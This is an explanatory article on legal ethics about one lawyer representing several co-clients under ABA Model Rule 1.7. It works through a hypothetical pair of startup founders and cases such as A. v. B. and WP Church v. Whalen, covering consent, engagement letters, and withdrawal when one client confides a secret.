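# Joint representation of co-clients and withdrawal when their interests diverge

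## What joint representation is and what a lawyer owes each client

Joint representation means that one lawyer or law firm represents two or more clients, called co-clients, in the same matter. Married couples use it when they want matching wills, heirs use it to divide an estate, and an employer and an employee may use it when someone sues them both. The lawyer owes each co-client the same duties the lawyer would owe a sole client. This makes the arrangement difficult because those duties developed for a lawyer with one client, and when co-clients want different things, fulfilling a duty to one can mean failing another.

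American law allows joint representation in most civil and business matters if the clients' interests are close enough and each client gives informed consent, which means agreeing after the lawyer explains the risks and alternatives. The main rule is Rule 1.7 of the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt with changes.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose two former colleagues, Ana and Ben, decide to start a company that will sell scheduling software to repair firms. Ana will put in $200,000 of her savings and keep her job for the first year. Ben will put in a working prototype that he wrote at home and work on it full time for a small salary. They have informally agreed to own half each. They go together to one lawyer, split the fee, and ask for a founders' agreement. The company does not exist yet, so the lawyer's clients are Ana and Ben themselves.

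The agreement must settle several questions the handshake left open: whether Ben or the company owns the prototype, whether Ben keeps his whole half if he leaves after six months, who decides when two equal owners disagree, whether Ana gets her $200,000 back first if the business closes, and whether either founder may work for a competitor while holding shares. On nearly all of these points, a term that helps one founder disadvantages the other, even though both want the company to succeed and they have not quarrelled.

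Rollock observes in *Professional Responsibility and Organization of the Family Business* that founders who want one lawyer have often already agreed on the general structure of the business and hope to keep the legal costs of starting it down. Missouri's version of Rule 1.7, the Missouri Supreme Court's *Conflict of Interest* (1985), follows the ABA's text almost word for word. Under one of its official comments, a lawyer may properly help two or more entrepreneurs organize a business. Under another, a lawyer whom several people ask to form a joint venture will probably be unable to recommend every position that each might take, because the lawyer also owes loyalty to the others.

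Both comments can be right because a conflict of interest, as the rule defines it, is not in itself a violation. A conflict exists if representing one client will be directly adverse to another, or if there is a significant risk that the lawyer's duties to someone else will materially limit the work for a client. A bare possibility of later harm does not count. A lawyer who finds a conflict has to get the clients' consent or, in the worst cases, decline the work.

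Lawyers also distinguish conflicts by how far they have developed. A latent conflict is a difference of interest between clients that could affect the lawyer's work but has not yet done so. An actual conflict forces the lawyer to serve one client at another's expense, or to hold back for one because of the other. When Ana and Ben first meet the lawyer, they have latent conflicts over the prototype, the shares and other matters, and the risk is large enough that the rule already treats their situation as a conflict requiring consent. Some weeks later, while the agreement is still in draft, Ben calls the lawyer without Ana and says in confidence that he has agreed to work for a competitor. Ana and Ben now have an actual conflict over the clause on competing businesses, which had been a routine drafting point.

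### Arrangements that resemble it

A large firm will often act for two clients who have never met, in unrelated matters. These clients have not agreed to share a lawyer, and neither expects to learn the other's business. Rule 1.7 still bars a lawyer from taking a case against a current client without that client's consent, even when the two matters are unrelated. Acting for two companies in unrelated lawsuits ordinarily does not create a conflict merely because the companies compete in the market.

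Under a common-interest agreement, which litigators often call a joint defense agreement, each party keeps a separate lawyer, and the lawyers agree to share confidential information to pursue a shared legal goal. If Ana and Ben had each hired a lawyer and let the lawyers cooperate, Ana's lawyer could still have advised her to reject Ben's terms.

A joint lawyer must be impartial, like a mediator, but Ana and Ben may each ask their lawyer "is this term good for me?" and expect a legal answer. A mediator helps people reach a settlement and owes them fairness, but they are not the mediator's clients, and the mediator does not advise either of them about their own interests.

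A lawyer can also enter into joint representation unintentionally. *Ethics of Joint Representation of the Franchisor, the Franchisee, and Their Officers* (Bleiman, Sturm and Dahlstrom, 2022) describes a 1986 Oregon case in which a lawyer for a group of franchisees wrote to the franchisor, the company that had licensed the business to them. The letter gave legal advice, included fee terms, and offered the franchisees' help in protecting the franchisor's interests. The Oregon Supreme Court held that the lawyer had made the franchisor a client too, and so had a conflict.

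### The duties and why two clients strain them

Every client has a right to loyalty, confidentiality, communication and independent judgment.

Loyalty means pursuing the client's interests without letting anyone else's interfere. A lawyer with two clients in one matter owes it equally to both, and so has to give up the partisanship that people normally expect from their lawyer. The Missouri Supreme Court's comments require the lawyer to make this clear to the clients, who may have to take more responsibility for their own decisions than if each had separate counsel. The main worry is that the lawyer will drift toward one client without noticing, rather than openly betray the other. Leveque's law review note *A Clumsy Couple* (2021) traces the case for Rule 1.7 largely to this fear, which a federal appeals court voiced in *IBM v. Levin* (1978). That decision concerned clients in unrelated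 matters. The danger seems greater when both clients want something from the same document, and when one of them, as Ana might, looks likely to bring the lawyer more work.

The duty of confidentiality forbids a lawyer to reveal information about the representation to anyone without permission. The duty of communication requires the lawyer to tell clients what they need to know to make their decisions. With one client these duties rarely conflict, because the person entitled to the information is also the person whose secret it is. Ben's telephone call brings them into conflict. Ana has a right to learn anything bearing on the representation that might affect her interests, and a co-founder's job with a competitor clearly does. Keeping quiet would let Ana sign an agreement without knowing about the job, but telling her would reveal something Ben thought he had said in confidence.

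Independent judgment is the duty to consider every course that might serve the client and to recommend the best one. This duty is harder to meet with two clients, even when neither has a secret. A lawyer acting only for Ana would press for vesting, under which Ben would earn his half over several years and forfeit the unearned part if he left. A lawyer acting only for Ben would reply that he should own some of his shares from the first day because the prototype already exists. A lawyer representing both can explain each argument but cannot advocate for either. In the words of the comments, the conflict "forecloses alternatives" that a client would otherwise have had.

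*The Ethics Involved in Representing Multiple Parties in a Business Transaction* (Jankowski, 1993) describes a Maryland case in which a lawyer named Kaplan represented both an investment company, Crest, and the Comstocks, a couple who put their farm into a joint animal-breeding business. Kaplan persuaded Mr. Comstock that a second lawyer did not need to look at the papers. Under the original agreement, once the new company had cleared its debts, it had either to return 97 acres to the couple for a dollar or to buy the land from them for five. The business did badly, and in 1967 Kaplan drafted a new agreement that removed this obligation and left the Comstocks with only a right to recover the house and one acre if the debts were repaid. A lawyer representing only the Comstocks would very likely have resisted giving up the 97 acres. In 1974 the Court of Special Appeals of Maryland declared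 the 1967 agreement void because Kaplan should by then have urged the couple to hire their own lawyer. The court did not ban joint representation in business deals, but it thought lawyers should generally avoid it.

### Where the rules come from

The Maryland judges relied on both the state's code of lawyer conduct and the common law of fiduciaries, which holds trustees, agents and lawyers to special loyalty because other people have to trust them. These sources usually overlap but have different legal effects. The ABA is a private body, so its Model Rules bind lawyers only where a state has adopted them, as Missouri's highest court did. A lawyer who breaks them faces professional discipline. The ABA did not intend a breach by itself to create a claim for damages, as Jankowski notes, so a client who sues relies on the common law of fiduciary duty and negligence. The American Law Institute,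 an organization of judges, professors and practitioners, summarized that law in its Restatement (Third) of the Law Governing Lawyers (2000), which courts often follow. Bleiman and colleagues quote its drafters' view that prohibitions on conflicts should be "no broader than necessary", since a strict rule also deprives people of the lawyer they want. Courts also have their own power over the lawyers who appear before them, and may remove a lawyer from a case or deny a fee.

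A lawyer's duties also depend on whether the client is current or former. A current client can object to the lawyer taking any case against them, related or not. After the representation ends, the lawyer must still keep the client's confidences. However, *What Justice Brandeis Taught Us About Conflicts of Interest* (Helm, 2010) explains that the bar on acting against a former client covers only the same matter or a substantially related one. This matters to co-clients because a quarrel can turn one or both of them into former clients within a day.

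### Why people share a lawyer

The most obvious reason to share a lawyer is money. Two lawyers would cost Ana and Ben roughly twice as much as one, and each would bill for reading the other's drafts. In many small matters, the clients will either share a lawyer or have none. Geoffrey Hazard, a leading American scholar of legal ethics, thought that in such cases the clients might need a "lawyer for the situation" instead of a lawyer each, provided that everyone got full disclosure and a list of their options. Lee, Hazard's student and later his colleague, recalls that Hazard considered this the most pragmatic answer to a widespread problem.

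Joint representation can also save time and preserve goodwill. Jankowski reports the argument that separate lawyers can complicate a simple deal and stir up disputes that the parties did not have. Bleiman and colleagues point out that in litigation and before regulators, joint representation gives co-clients a coordinated strategy and a consistent message, which leave no discrepancies for a skilled adversary to exploit. Lawyers have their own motive as well, since Jankowski notes that a lawyer who turns down a joint request from two existing clients may lose the future business of both.

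However, if the co-clients fall out, the lawyer will ordinarily have to withdraw from representing all of them, and they will pay for two new lawyers after having paid for one. The saving therefore depends on their continuing to agree, and they choose joint representation when they know least about how the venture will go.

### From "counsel for the situation" to Rule 1.7

American lawyers have never settled how far to encourage joint representation. The ABA's first code, the Canons of Professional Ethics of 1908, dealt with the whole subject in Canon 6, which allowed a lawyer to represent conflicting interests if everyone concerned consented after full disclosure. The canon faced a major public test in 1916, when President Wilson nominated Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer and reformer, to the Supreme Court. Hearings opened on February 9, and the fight lasted four months. By the custom of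 the time, Brandeis did not testify. His opponents brought twelve charges against his conduct as a lawyer, most of them about conflicts of interest. Dzienkowski (2016), in *The Contributions of Louis Brandeis to the Law of Lawyering*, has no doubt that antisemitism and hostility to Brandeis's economic views drove the campaign, but it also raised legitimate questions about one lawyer representing several clients.

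In the Lennox matter, Brandeis represented a creditor of a failing company when someone acting for the company approached him. He agreed to act as trustee of its property and to give everybody "a square deal" (quoted in Cochran 2013, *Louis D. Brandeis and the Lawyer Advocacy System*). The company went into bankruptcy anyway. Lennox's new lawyer, Sherman Whipple, asked Brandeis whom he had been representing when he gave certain advice, and Brandeis replied that he supposed he was "counsel for the situation". His accusers said he had advised Lennox to hand over his assets for the creditors' benefit and had then used that step as grounds for a bankruptcy petition against him. In the Warren matter, Brandeis put a family's paper mill into a trust and leased property from the trust to several members of the family. When a lawsuit later attacked the lease, he defended it on behalf of the relatives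 who held it. The committee spent most of its time on a different kind of charge, that he had opposed a former client, the United Shoe Machinery Company. The Senate confirmed him on June 1 by 47 votes to 22.

Under Canon 6, the Lennox and Warren charges depend on what Brandeis told his clients, which nobody could prove because he had no written consents to produce. The committee's sample was also skewed because, as Dzienkowski observes, all the disputed representations had ended badly, and few people examine a lawyer's decision to act for everyone when the deal succeeds.

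Later writers drew opposite lessons from the episode. John Frank, a prominent practitioner who reviewed the charges in 1965, found no breach of the professional norms of the day, but he called "counsel for the situation" one of the most unfortunate phrases Brandeis ever uttered and concluded that lawyers should never take the role. Hazard thought the role could be the best service a lawyer has to offer, if the clients understood the arrangement and trusted the lawyer's judgment. Thomas Shaffer, another ethics scholar, defended it for families because he thought separate lawyers would damage their shared interest. The historian Clyde Spillenger thought Brandeis decided for himself what was good for his clients and left them little voice. Spillenger's objection is perhaps the one most worth keeping, because it applies even when the outcome is fair. If Ana and Ben's lawyer privately settles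 on a sensible division of shares and steers both of them toward it, neither has had a lawyer in the ordinary sense.

The ABA's next code, in 1969, was closer to Frank's view and urged lawyers to resolve all doubts against taking clients with potentially differing interests. The Model Rules of 1983 were closer to the view of Hazard, who was the drafting commission's reporter, or chief drafter. Rule 2.2 covered a lawyer acting as "intermediary" between clients. A lawyer could take this role if each client consented after an explanation of the risks, if the lawyer reasonably believed the matter could end on terms compatible with every client's best interests, and if failure would do little harm to any of them. If any client asked, the lawyer had to withdraw and could not go on representing any of them in that matter. Founders forming a partnership were a standard example, so in the 1990s Ana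 and Ben's lawyer would have worked under Rule 2.2 in most states that had adopted the ABA's text.

The ABA deleted the rule in 2002. Vermont deleted its version too, and the Vermont Rules of Professional Conduct's *Rule 2.2* (2009) attributes the change to confusion between "intermediation" and mediation. Both now have a separate rule for lawyers who serve as neutrals, and both cover joint representation in Rule 1.7 and its comments. Much of the old rule's substance remains there in softer form. For instance, the strict duty to stop representing every client is now a statement of what will ordinarily happen.

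Some lawyers think the move left deals under a rule made for lawsuits. Leveque would add separate provisions to Rule 1.7 for transactional lawyers. She thinks they have less need of a ban on conflicts because the parties to a deal, unlike those to a lawsuit, have overlapping interests. Susan Shapiro, whose survey of law firms across Illinois is reported by Leveque, doubts that any deal is so friendly. Price, payment terms and disclosure all divide the parties, and some deals have higher stakes than a routine lawsuit. Shapiro also found that many firms now refuse to act for one party to a transaction if they represent another in an unrelated matter, whereas a few decades earlier firms had commonly represented several parties to the same transaction.

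## How a lawyer may take on co-clients

Before starting joint work, a lawyer applying Rule 1.7 identifies the clients, decides whether their interests conflict, and decides whether the clients can validly consent to that conflict. The lawyer explains the conflict and asks for consent only after these steps. *Confidentiality, Loyalty, and Conflicts of Interest* (Banks, Canic and Marchiano, 2026) takes franchise lawyers through the process in that order. A lawyer who collects signatures first may get consent that isn't valid.

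Even a first conversation can prevent a lawyer from later representing one of the potential co-clients. The Colorado Bar Association's *Ethical Considerations in the Joint Representation of Clients in the Same Matter* (Formal Opinion 135, 2018) explains that anyone who discusses hiring a lawyer becomes a "prospective client" with some protection, even if they never hire the lawyer. Suppose Ben goes to the first meeting alone and admits that his old employer might have a claim to the prototype. If the founders then decide not to share a lawyer, this lawyer may be unable to represent Ana, because the admission could seriously harm Ben. The lawyer can avoid this problem if Ben agrees beforehand that nothing he discloses will prevent the lawyer from representing Ana.

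### Finding the conflict

Of the two kinds of conflict in paragraph (a), direct adversity is far less common among co-clients than a significant risk that the lawyer's duties to one client will materially limit the work for another. To judge that risk, the lawyer has to estimate how likely the clients' interests are to diverge, and whether a divergence would distort the lawyer's judgment or rule out steps that one client should reasonably take.

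The Colorado Bar Association lists warning signs unrelated to disputes between the clients, including the lawyer's long relationship with only one of them and unequal payment. If Ana paid the whole fee because Ben has no savings, the lawyer would have to consider whether wanting to keep her happy might affect the advice to Ben.

The North Carolina State Bar's version omits "significant risk", so a conflict exists whenever other duties "may" materially limit the work. That looks like a lower threshold, but the comments still exclude a mere possibility of later harm, so the practical difference is probably small.

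### Which conflicts clients can accept

Under paragraph (b), the lawyer may go ahead despite a conflict if four conditions hold:

1. The lawyer reasonably believes that they can represent each client competently and diligently.
2. No law prohibits the representation.
3. Neither client is asserting a claim against the other in the same litigation or other proceeding before a tribunal.
4. Each client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.

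The first condition is the most important in business matters. A lawyer's confidence must be reasonable as well as sincere, and the comments rule out representing clients who are about to enter a contentious negotiation with each other. The second condition covers laws such as those in some states that forbid one lawyer from defending two people in a capital case. The third does not apply to mediation, because a mediator is not a tribunal, but the first may still prevent one lawyer from representing both sides in a mediation.

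Lawyers disagree about whether one lawyer may represent co-clients when one of them could bring a claim against another but has not. Banks and colleagues imagine a customer who is injured in a franchised store and sues both the franchisee and the franchisor. If the franchisee could bring a claim against the franchisor, Banks and colleagues think one lawyer should not represent both, even with consent, because the lawyer would have to advise the franchisee about a claim that hurts the franchisor. The Colorado Bar Association is more permissive and would let co-defendants in a civil case agree not to blame each other, provided they understand what they are giving up.

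The Colorado position seems closer to the text. The third condition covers only claims that a client asserts, so an unfiled claim falls under the first, where its value matters a great deal. A franchisee might sensibly give up a weak claim to save the cost of a second lawyer. But it is hard to see how a lawyer who also represents the franchisor could reasonably recommend giving up the right to recover everything the customer wins.

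### WP Church v. Whalen

Consent is harder to judge when one client is a company, because a company can agree only through the people who run it. This is hardest in a derivative suit, in which an owner sues on the company's behalf, usually because the managers who would decide whether to sue are the people accused. Those managers often want one firm to represent both them and the company.

North Carolina's Business Court, which hears complex commercial cases, first addressed whether one firm may represent both a company and the people who control it in a family dispute over a fuel distributor. Two minority shareholders accused the couple who controlled the company of mismanaging it, partly to advance their son. Davis (2021), in *Mauck v. Cherry Oil Co., Inc*, found that courts elsewhere had taken three approaches. Some required separate lawyers in nearly every derivative suit, and others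 required them only once the interests of the company and its directors diverged. The most common approach required separate lawyers only when the suit alleged serious fraud or self-dealing. Judge Davis adopted a version of the third approach, which Fox Rothschild's *One Law Firm, Two Clients, Three Times the Complexity* (2021) summarizes as whether there are "serious charges of wrongdoing". He allowed the firm to continue representing both the couple and the company.

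The court reached the opposite result in *WP Church, LLC v. Whalen* (Davis, 2026). Patrick Whalen was the sole manager of 5Church Charleston, which ran a restaurant in South Carolina. In May 2025, WP Church, one of the company's investors, demanded that the company sue him. Whalen refused, and WP Church brought a derivative suit the next month, alleging that he had moved more than $4.2 million of the company's money to his other restaurants and to personal expenses. On February 11, 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the suit. He had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that Whalen did these things.

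Cranfill Sumner's *When Advocacy and Ethics Collide* reports on a separate order about the law firm that represented both Whalen and the company. The court held that informed consent could not cure the conflict. The complaint alleged fraud, theft and conflicted transactions of more than $5 million, Whalen effectively controlled the company, and no disinterested person had approved the arrangement. The court raised the issue itself, disqualified the firm, and struck every filing the firm had made for the company. The two dollar figures may come from related suits, since the company was not a party to the one in which Davis ruled on February 11. Fowler (2026), in *NC Biz Court Bulletin*, reports that the court "partially" disqualified counsel in what is apparently the same restaurant dispute, which suggests that the firm could keep defending Whalen.

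The company's consent would have been defective even if the allegations had been milder. Under North Carolina's Rule 1.13(g), when a company must consent to sharing a lawyer with one of its managers, the consent must come from the shareholders or from a suitable official other than that manager. Whalen was the only manager, so no other manager could consent for the company. It is less clear whether a vote by the other owners would have made the joint representation permissible, given how serious the allegations were.

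### What the lawyer tells co-clients first

If the clients can accept the conflict, the lawyer has to explain what accepting it means. Under the comments the Missouri Supreme Court adopted with its rule, the explanation must cover the advantages and risks of sharing a lawyer and the effects on loyalty, confidentiality and privilege.

The lawyer should explain to Ana and Ben, perhaps using the vesting of Ben's shares as an example, that a lawyer who represents both of them cannot favor either. The lawyer should also tell them that relevant information will be shared between them, and that the lawyer will have to withdraw if one insists on keeping something material from the other. If they later sue each other, attorney-client privilege will not keep what either told the lawyer out of that case.

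The lawyer also has to explain what happens if the arrangement fails, including the usual duty to withdraw from representing all the co-clients and the "additional cost, embarrassment and recrimination" that the comments warn about. Each co-client may still fire the lawyer at any time and has the protections of a former client afterwards.

Consent must be confirmed in writing, but the clients need not sign anything. An email from the lawyer recording their spoken consent is enough, although the lawyer still needs to talk to them and give them time to ask questions. The Colorado Bar Association adds that a lawyer should consider how experienced each client is, and that the lawyer may insist that one of them get independent advice about whether to consent.

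Sometimes the lawyer cannot make the necessary disclosure. Suppose Ben had mentioned the competitor's job before Ana consented and had refused to let the lawyer tell her. The lawyer could not properly have asked for her consent, because she would not have known the most important fact.

### A letter for Ana and Ben

The Colorado Bar Association advises lawyers to put these matters into the engagement letter, along with who pays and what happens if the clients fall out. For Ana and Ben, the main terms might read:

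1. The lawyer represents Ana and Ben, and no one else, in preparing their founders' agreement. The lawyer will represent the company after it is formed only if both founders agree in writing.
2. The lawyer will explain how each term affects each founder, but will not argue for one against the other. Either founder may show any draft to another lawyer before signing.
3. The lawyer will share with each founder anything the other tells the lawyer that matters to the agreement, even if it was said in private. The one exception is the source code of Ben's prototype, which Ana agrees she does not need to see. If either founder asks the lawyer to withhold anything else that matters, the lawyer will have to withdraw.
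4. If Ana and Ben sue each other over the agreement, neither can rely on attorney-client privilege to keep their communications with the lawyer out of the case.
5. Each founder pays half the fee. If one later pays more, the lawyer will not give that founder's wishes extra weight.
6. Either founder may revoke consent at any time by writing to the lawyer, who will promptly tell the other founder and stop work.
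7. If the lawyer can no longer represent both founders, the lawyer will represent neither of them in this matter, and will not later represent one against the other over the company.

Under the third term, Ben would know before he telephoned that the lawyer could not simply keep his news from Ana. Whether the term would also let the lawyer tell her over his objection is disputed, because an ABA committee doubts that clients can give informed consent to the disclosure of a harmful secret that does not yet exist. The exception for source code follows an example in the comments, where two clients in a joint venture agree that the lawyer may keep one client's trade secrets from the other. The exception would no longer apply if the code became important to Ana, for example because Ben had copied part of it from his old employer.

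The sixth term is stricter than the rule. When one client revokes consent, the comments sometimes allow the lawyer to keep representing the other, depending on why the first client did so, what the other client reasonably expected, and who would be harmed if the lawyer withdrew.

Some letters go further and name the client who will keep the lawyer after a split. The Colorado Bar Association cites two cases in which courts upheld such terms, one from California in 1995 and a federal one from Pennsylvania in 2001. In both, a company kept its law firm after falling out with an employee the firm had also represented. The association advises lawyers to check whether the later conflict is the kind the clients had in mind when they signed. A general, open-ended waiver is usually ineffective, though courts are more willing to enforce a waiver by an experienced client who had independent advice. Ana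 and Ben are new to this, and neither was the lawyer's client before. A term letting Ana keep the lawyer would give Ben good reason to doubt the lawyer's impartiality from the first day, so their letter requires the lawyer to stop representing both if they split.

### One settlement offer for two clients

Co-clients cannot use the engagement letter to consent in advance to every later decision. Under Model Rule 1.8(g), a lawyer may not help make an aggregate settlement, which resolves the claims of two or more clients together, unless each client gives informed consent in a writing that the client signs. The lawyer must first disclose all the claims involved and each person's share in the settlement. The lawyer cannot do this before the terms exist, so a promise in the letter to accept whatever the lawyer negotiates would not satisfy the rule.

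Suppose Ana and Ben also hire the lawyer to sue their old employer for unpaid bonuses. Ana claims $90,000 and has an 80% chance of winning, so her claim is worth about $72,000 before trial costs. Ben claims $60,000 but has only a 30% chance, so his is worth about $18,000. The employer offers $100,000 for both claims, but only if both founders accept.

The offer is $10,000 more than the two claims are worth together, so both founders could gain from it. But if they divide it in proportion to what each claimed, Ana gets $60,000 and Ben gets $40,000, and Ana would do better to go to trial. Both gain only if Ana gets between $72,000 and $82,000. A lawyer representing only Ben would keep quiet about the weakness of his claim and ask for half. The joint lawyer has to tell both founders what each claim is worth, which helps Ana and weakens Ben's bargaining position.

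An opponent can also divide co-clients with an offer, sometimes deliberately. The employer might agree to pay Ana and offer Ben nothing, or require Ben alone to give up an unrelated right. The Colorado Bar Association warns that the lawyer may then have to withdraw unless both clients give informed consent to keeping the same lawyer.

### Joint clients by accident

A lawyer can also gain a second client without sending a letter. Under the Restatement, a person who seeks a lawyer's help can become a client even if the lawyer never agrees, as long as the lawyer fails to refuse and should realize that the person is reasonably relying on the lawyer.

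Company lawyers are especially at risk of taking on a co-client unintentionally. Suppose customer records leak from Ana and Ben's company, and the company's lawyer interviews its support engineer about the leak. She asks whether she could be personally liable, and the lawyer reassures her and tells her what to say to the customers. She may now reasonably think that the lawyer represents her too. If the company later blames her for the leak, she can object to its lawyer acting against her, and she may claim a say over what the company does with the interview.

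Lawyers guard against this with an *Upjohn* warning, named after a 1981 Supreme Court decision about privilege in a company's internal investigation. Before the interview, the lawyer tells the employee that the lawyer represents only the company. The lawyer also explains that the conversation is privileged, but that the privilege belongs to the company, which may disclose what the employee says without her permission. Model Rule 1.13(f) requires the lawyer to explain who the client is whenever the lawyer knows, or reasonably should know, that the company's interests are adverse to the employee's.

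The warning protects the company only if the lawyer acts consistently with it. If the engineer asks about her own liability after the warning, the lawyer should tell her to consult her own lawyer, because answering could undo that protection.

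## When one co-client tells the lawyer a secret

In the engagement letter, the lawyer promises to share with both Ana and Ben anything that matters to their agreement. Many co-clients start without such a term. Some who have one still ask the lawyer to keep a secret, as Ben does when he calls about his job with a competitor.

The lawyer must now keep Ben's secret under Rule 1.6 but must disclose it to Ana under Rule 1.4, and neither rule has an exception for co-clients. The Colorado Bar Association notes that Rule 1.6 covers information from any source, not only what the client says in confidence.

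Continuing to represent both clients in silence does not help, because Ana might ask next week whether the clause on competing businesses is worth arguing over. The lawyer would then have to either draw on what Ben said to answer honestly or mislead her with a vague answer.

### Comment 31

Under comment 31 to Rule 1.7, the ABA's official guidance on this problem, continuing to represent both clients "will almost certainly be inadequate" if one of them asks the lawyer to hide relevant information from the other. The remedy, as in the third term of Ana and Ben's letter, is to agree at the outset to share information and to withdraw if a client insists on secrecy.

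The comment applies only to secrets that matter to the joint work. If Ben confides that he finds Ana's jokes tiresome, the lawyer can ignore it. Whether a secret matters can be harder to judge in families. *Joint Representation of Spouses in Estate Planning* (1998), an article in the Florida Bar's journal, quotes an example from the American College of Trust and Estate Counsel, an organization of estate lawyers. In it, a lawyer planning a couple's estates might decide that there is no need to tell one spouse about the other's past affair.

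The lawyer has to stop acting for both clients, but, as the Colorado Bar Association points out, Comment 31 does not settle whether the departing lawyer may tell Ana what Ben said. Ethics committees, courts and scholars have given four different answers for cases where the clients made no agreement beforehand.

### Silence and withdrawal

The closest match to Ben's call is the New York State Bar Association's *Opinion 555* (1984). Two partners, A and B, shared a lawyer. B said he wanted to tell the lawyer something "in confidence" and then revealed that he was breaching the partnership agreement. The lawyer had never warned the partners about secrets and did not object when B asked for confidentiality. B later refused to tell A. A majority of the ethics committee concluded that the lawyer could not tell A and had to withdraw from the partnership's affairs.

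The majority started from the law of agency. An agent working for both parties to a transaction may not tell one of them the other's confidential information, such as the price that party is willing to pay, and must stop advising if he cannot advise fairly without disclosing it. If A and B ever sued each other, attorney-client privilege would not keep B's statement out of court. The majority concluded that the lawyer must still protect it, because this exception belongs to the law of evidence and the lawyer's duty of confidentiality is wider. The majority also would not infer that B had agreed to sharing simply by hiring a lawyer jointly, because the disclosure would obviously hurt B.

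The dissenters thought this left A defenseless. A would lose the partnership's lawyer without an explanation, and on their reading of the majority's view the lawyer could not even mention a conflict of interest or brief A's new lawyer. Only B, who had broken the agreement, would benefit. The lawyer could testify in a later lawsuit, but A might never learn enough to bring one. The dissenters also objected that the lawyer already had a duty to inform both partners, and that A should not lose that protection because the lawyer carelessly let B confide.

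Florida's ethics committee sided with the majority in Advisory Opinion 95-4 (1997). A lawyer had long represented a husband and wife and had drawn up wills that mainly benefited the surviving spouse. Some months later, the husband told the lawyer that he had signed a codicil, an amendment to his will, drafted by another firm. It left a substantial gift to a woman with whom he was having an affair. The committee held that the lawyer could not tell the wife and had no discretion. It rejected the argument that spouses expect a shared lawyer to tell both of them everything, calling predictions about a typical client's expectations "risky business". It thought lawyers needed "an unambiguous rule".

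The estate lawyers who had requested the opinion first wanted discretion, but later adopted the committee's view. They argued that a spouse who confides something and forbids the lawyer to pass it on has ended the agreement to share, so the lawyer must tell the other spouse that the agreement has ended but not what the secret is. This approach favors the client who confides last, because everything shared earlier stays available to both. Ben could read all of Ana's disclosures, then end the arrangement when his turn came to disclose something.

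The Florida committee's first draft would have required lawyers to explain their position on secrets at the start of every joint representation, but the final version dropped that requirement. Dropping it seems to fit poorly with a rule of silence, because Ana could then hire a lawyer jointly with Ben without learning that the lawyer would keep Ben's secrets from her.

The D.C. Bar's *Ethics Opinion 296* (2000) applied the same approach to an employer and a foreign employee who shared a law firm. The firm obtained a trainee visa for the employee, and the employer paid and signed the petition under penalty of perjury. After the firm won an extension, the employee volunteered to the firm that she had falsified her credentials. Because the clients had no agreement about secrets, the committee held that the firm could not tell the employer, a result it conceded "may seem unpalatable". Before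 withdrawing, the firm had to ask the employee for permission to tell the employer, or urge her to do so herself. The D.C. Bar now warns that rule amendments of February 2007 substantively affected this opinion, so it is a better guide to the argument than to current practice there.

### What the departing lawyer may say

Even under a rule of silence, lawyers disagree about how much the other client may hear. In the first draft of the Florida opinion, the lawyer was to cite only "professional obligations." The estate lawyers objected that such a cryptic notice might deceive the wife about how much danger her interests were in. Under the final version, the lawyer should tell both spouses that a conflict of interest prevents the lawyer from continuing to represent them, and may advise each to hire a separate lawyer. The committee accepted that the wife would almost certainly become suspicious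 and might guess the secret.

In the visa case, the D.C. committee thought the employer was entitled to know at least which ethics rule had led to the withdrawal. The firm could also disown the visa petition if someone might still be harmed by relying on it, but could not explain why.

Comment l to section 60 of the Restatement goes further and requires the lawyer to withdraw unless the confiding client agrees to share the secret. When withdrawing, the lawyer may warn the other client that something has come to light that seriously affects that client's interests, and that the co-client will not let the lawyer reveal it. A note to Ana might read: "I can no longer act for you and Ben. I have learned something that seriously affects your interests, and Ben has not allowed me to tell you what it is. Please see your own lawyer before you sign anything."

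Because there are only two co-clients, Ana will know from a warning like this that the secret is Ben's and that it is bad for her. The lawyer should explain this to Ben before sending the warning, and he may then prefer to tell her himself.

### Discretion to disclose

Comment l also lets the lawyer go beyond a warning and reveal the secret itself if, in the lawyer's reasonable judgment, "the immediacy and magnitude of the risk" to the other client outweigh the confiding client's interest in secrecy. An earlier draft made disclosure mandatory, but the American Law Institute's governing council made it discretionary.

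Two illustrations from a 1996 draft show how the test works. In both, a husband and wife have made wills leaving most of their property to each other, and the husband then asks their lawyer to set up a trust for a child he has kept secret from his wife for years. If the money would come from a gift he had planned to leave to charity, the wife loses nothing, and the lawyer may create the trust without telling her. If the trust would significantly reduce what she stands to inherit, the lawyer must withdraw unless the husband relents, and may then tell her some or all of the truth. The secret child and the likely distress are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the wife's financial stake.

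The American College of Trust and Estate Counsel also favors letting the lawyer decide whether to tell the wife, but it wants the lawyer to first try persuading the husband to share the secret. The lawyer can remind him that the couple expected to share information, and that a court might invalidate the wills if he hides something important. If this fails, the lawyer weighs the clients' reasonable expectations, any agreement they made, and the harm that telling or not telling would cause.

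Ana has a lot at stake, but she has signed nothing. Warning her to see her own lawyer before signing would probably protect her money, which weakens the case for revealing the job. The case becomes much stronger if she ignores the warning and is about to transfer the $200,000.

The main objection to discretion is that the lawyer has to choose between two clients just after their interests have diverged, and neither client can predict the choice. Still, a rule of silence also favors one client over the other, since it determines in advance that the lawyer will always protect the one with the secret.

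### *A. v. B.*

New Jersey's Supreme Court allowed disclosure on different grounds in *A. v. B. v. Hill Wallack* (1999), usually called *A. v. B.* In October 1997 a husband and wife hired Hill Wallack, a firm of about sixty lawyers, to plan their estates. Each signed a letter headed "Waiver of Conflict of Interest", which explained that information from one spouse could become available to the other but did not expressly permit the firm to pass on confidential information. A clerk then misspelled the couple's surname when opening the file.

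In January 1998, before the couple had signed their wills, a woman hired the firm's family lawyers to bring a paternity claim against the husband. They searched for conflicts under the correct spelling of his name and found none. When they wrote to the husband, he neither objected nor mentioned that he was also the firm's client. He hired other lawyers and denied that the child was his, but a DNA test showed that he was the father. Negotiations over child support failed, and the mother sued.

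The couple then signed their wills at Hill Wallack's office. Each left most of their estate to the other, or to their own descendants if the other had already died. In New Jersey, descendants include children born outside marriage. If the wife died first, her property would go to her husband, and some of it might later pass to a child she had never heard of.

The firm discovered its mistake when it asked the husband's new lawyers for details of his assets and they replied that it already had them. It withdrew from the mother's case and wrote to the husband that, unless he told his wife about the child first, it would tell her that the child existed but not who the child was. He brought the firm into the paternity suit to stop the disclosure. The trial court refused to block it, an appeals court sided with him, and on April 15, 1999, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the firm.

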